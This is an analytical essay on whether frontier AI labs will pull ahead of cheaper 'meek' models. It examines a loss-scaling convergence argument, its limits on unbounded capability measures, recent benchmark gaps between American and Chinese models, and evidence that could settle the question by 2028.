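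Even a compounding effect would concentrate development only if rivals couldn't share it. They can buy access to most of the leaders' models, so they miss out mainly on the unreleased ones. Those seem to matter, since adding recent internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that Anthropic gets a larger boost in engineering than OpenAI, which gets much more than Google DeepMind.

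So far, this hasn't given any lab a lasting lead over its closest rival, since OpenAI matched Fable 5.2 within days. But the gap between the leaders and everyone else grew in the autumn. AI-assisted research could be one cause, but differences in compute would also widen the gap.

### Will cheaper models converge on the leaders?

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, by MIT researchers Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), makes the strongest argument that the leaders' advantage will shrink. It compares a leader that keeps increasing its spending with a "meek" developer that spends the same amount on every training run. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, and both train on the same kind of text.

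The argument uses a model's *loss*, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. Loss falls with compute (C), but ever more slowly:

loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7, because text is partly unpredictable. The relevant measure is therefore how far the loss exceeds 1.7. The paper assumes that each year chips give 1.4 times as much computing per dollar and better algorithms make each operation 2.8 times as useful, so the meek developer's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year. The leader also increases its spending 3.6-fold a year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold a year.

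If both start with a $1,000 training run, the formula gives:

| Year | Leader's spending on a run | Meek model's excess loss | Leader's excess loss | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, because the leader has almost no excess loss left to remove. No company could spend what the last row requires, but a leader that spent less would have an even smaller advantage.

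#### What the argument leaves out

The convergence depends on how capability is measured. A follow-up paper, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), proves that the gap eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit. On a measure without one, the gap closes only if performance grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

They give the example of two software engineers. One checks an AI's code every few hours and wants it to be right each time. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a cheap model will eventually do almost as well as an expensive one. The other wants to hand over the longest job the AI can finish. The length of that job has no natural limit, so a model trained with more compute stays more useful. Chess ability also looks different on different measures, since the best engines keep improving but a cheap phone can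 already beat the world champion.

The ECI has no upper limit, and its scores rise roughly with the logarithm of compute. At the 2025 paper's growth rates, a developer with a fixed budget would improve about half as fast as the leader. If the leader gained 14 points a year, the developer would gain seven, and the gap between them would widen by seven points a year.

Another weak point is the assumption that progress is shared. If the leaders kept half of the improvement in algorithms secret (in logarithmic terms), the gap in loss after ten years would be 0.21 instead of 0.09. AI-assisted research makes this more likely, because a lab can keep its own AI's discoveries secret.

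Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that their model may not apply to AI trained with reinforcement learning or on text written by other AI. AI trained in these ways is no longer just imitating a fixed body of human text, so its loss on that text may be a poor measure of what it can do. Leading developers now rely heavily on both methods, so this is the most serious objection to using the argument in 2026.

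#### What recent models show

Recent ECI scores do not show Chinese models catching up. China's best new model was three points behind the record in January 2025, almost seven behind a year later, and about five behind in July 2026. Chinese developers did much better than the formula predicts for a fixed budget, but their budgets were growing and they could learn from American models.

The late-2026 releases also show no sign that the leaders are running into a limit. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to models released up to June, projected a record score of about 168 for early November, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174. Fable 5.2's score of 174 is at the top of that range. GPT-6 Astra was almost four points above the line in September, and Gemini 4 Argon was about one point below it in October.

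Results on tests with a maximum score fit the convergence argument better. For example, Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 nearly tie on GPQA Diamond. The 2025 paper also found that models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had moved closer to the best model on a multiple-choice exam. With models grouped by size instead of price, the gap seemed constant or growing.

Both sides could therefore be right. Cheap models could catch up on most routine work while the leaders stay ahead in long projects and contests against other AI.

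### What would count against each side?

At Epoch's illustrative growth rates, Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share of working compute would rise from 18% at the end of 2025 to about 40% by autumn 2028. If their share is still below 30% by then, the case that they are absorbing the world's compute would look much weaker. A smaller shortfall would be weak evidence, because the estimates are uncertain by several percentage points.

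If AI-assisted research only sustains the past year's pace, the ECI record should reach about 220 by December 2028. At the older rate of 14 points a year, it would reach about 203. A score near 203 would be evidence against the claim that AI has lastingly sped up research, and strong evidence against the claim that the effect compounds. The case for concentration would also be weaker if the pace stayed high but Chinese developers kept the gap in points constant, since that would suggest that the benefits were spreading.

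A good test of the convergence argument is a hard benchmark with a maximum score and questions that developers haven't trained on. On HLE-Diamond, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about 30 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 in October 2026. If the leaders are close to the maximum by the end of 2028 but the best cheap models are still 30 points behind, the argument will have failed on the kind of test where it should work best.
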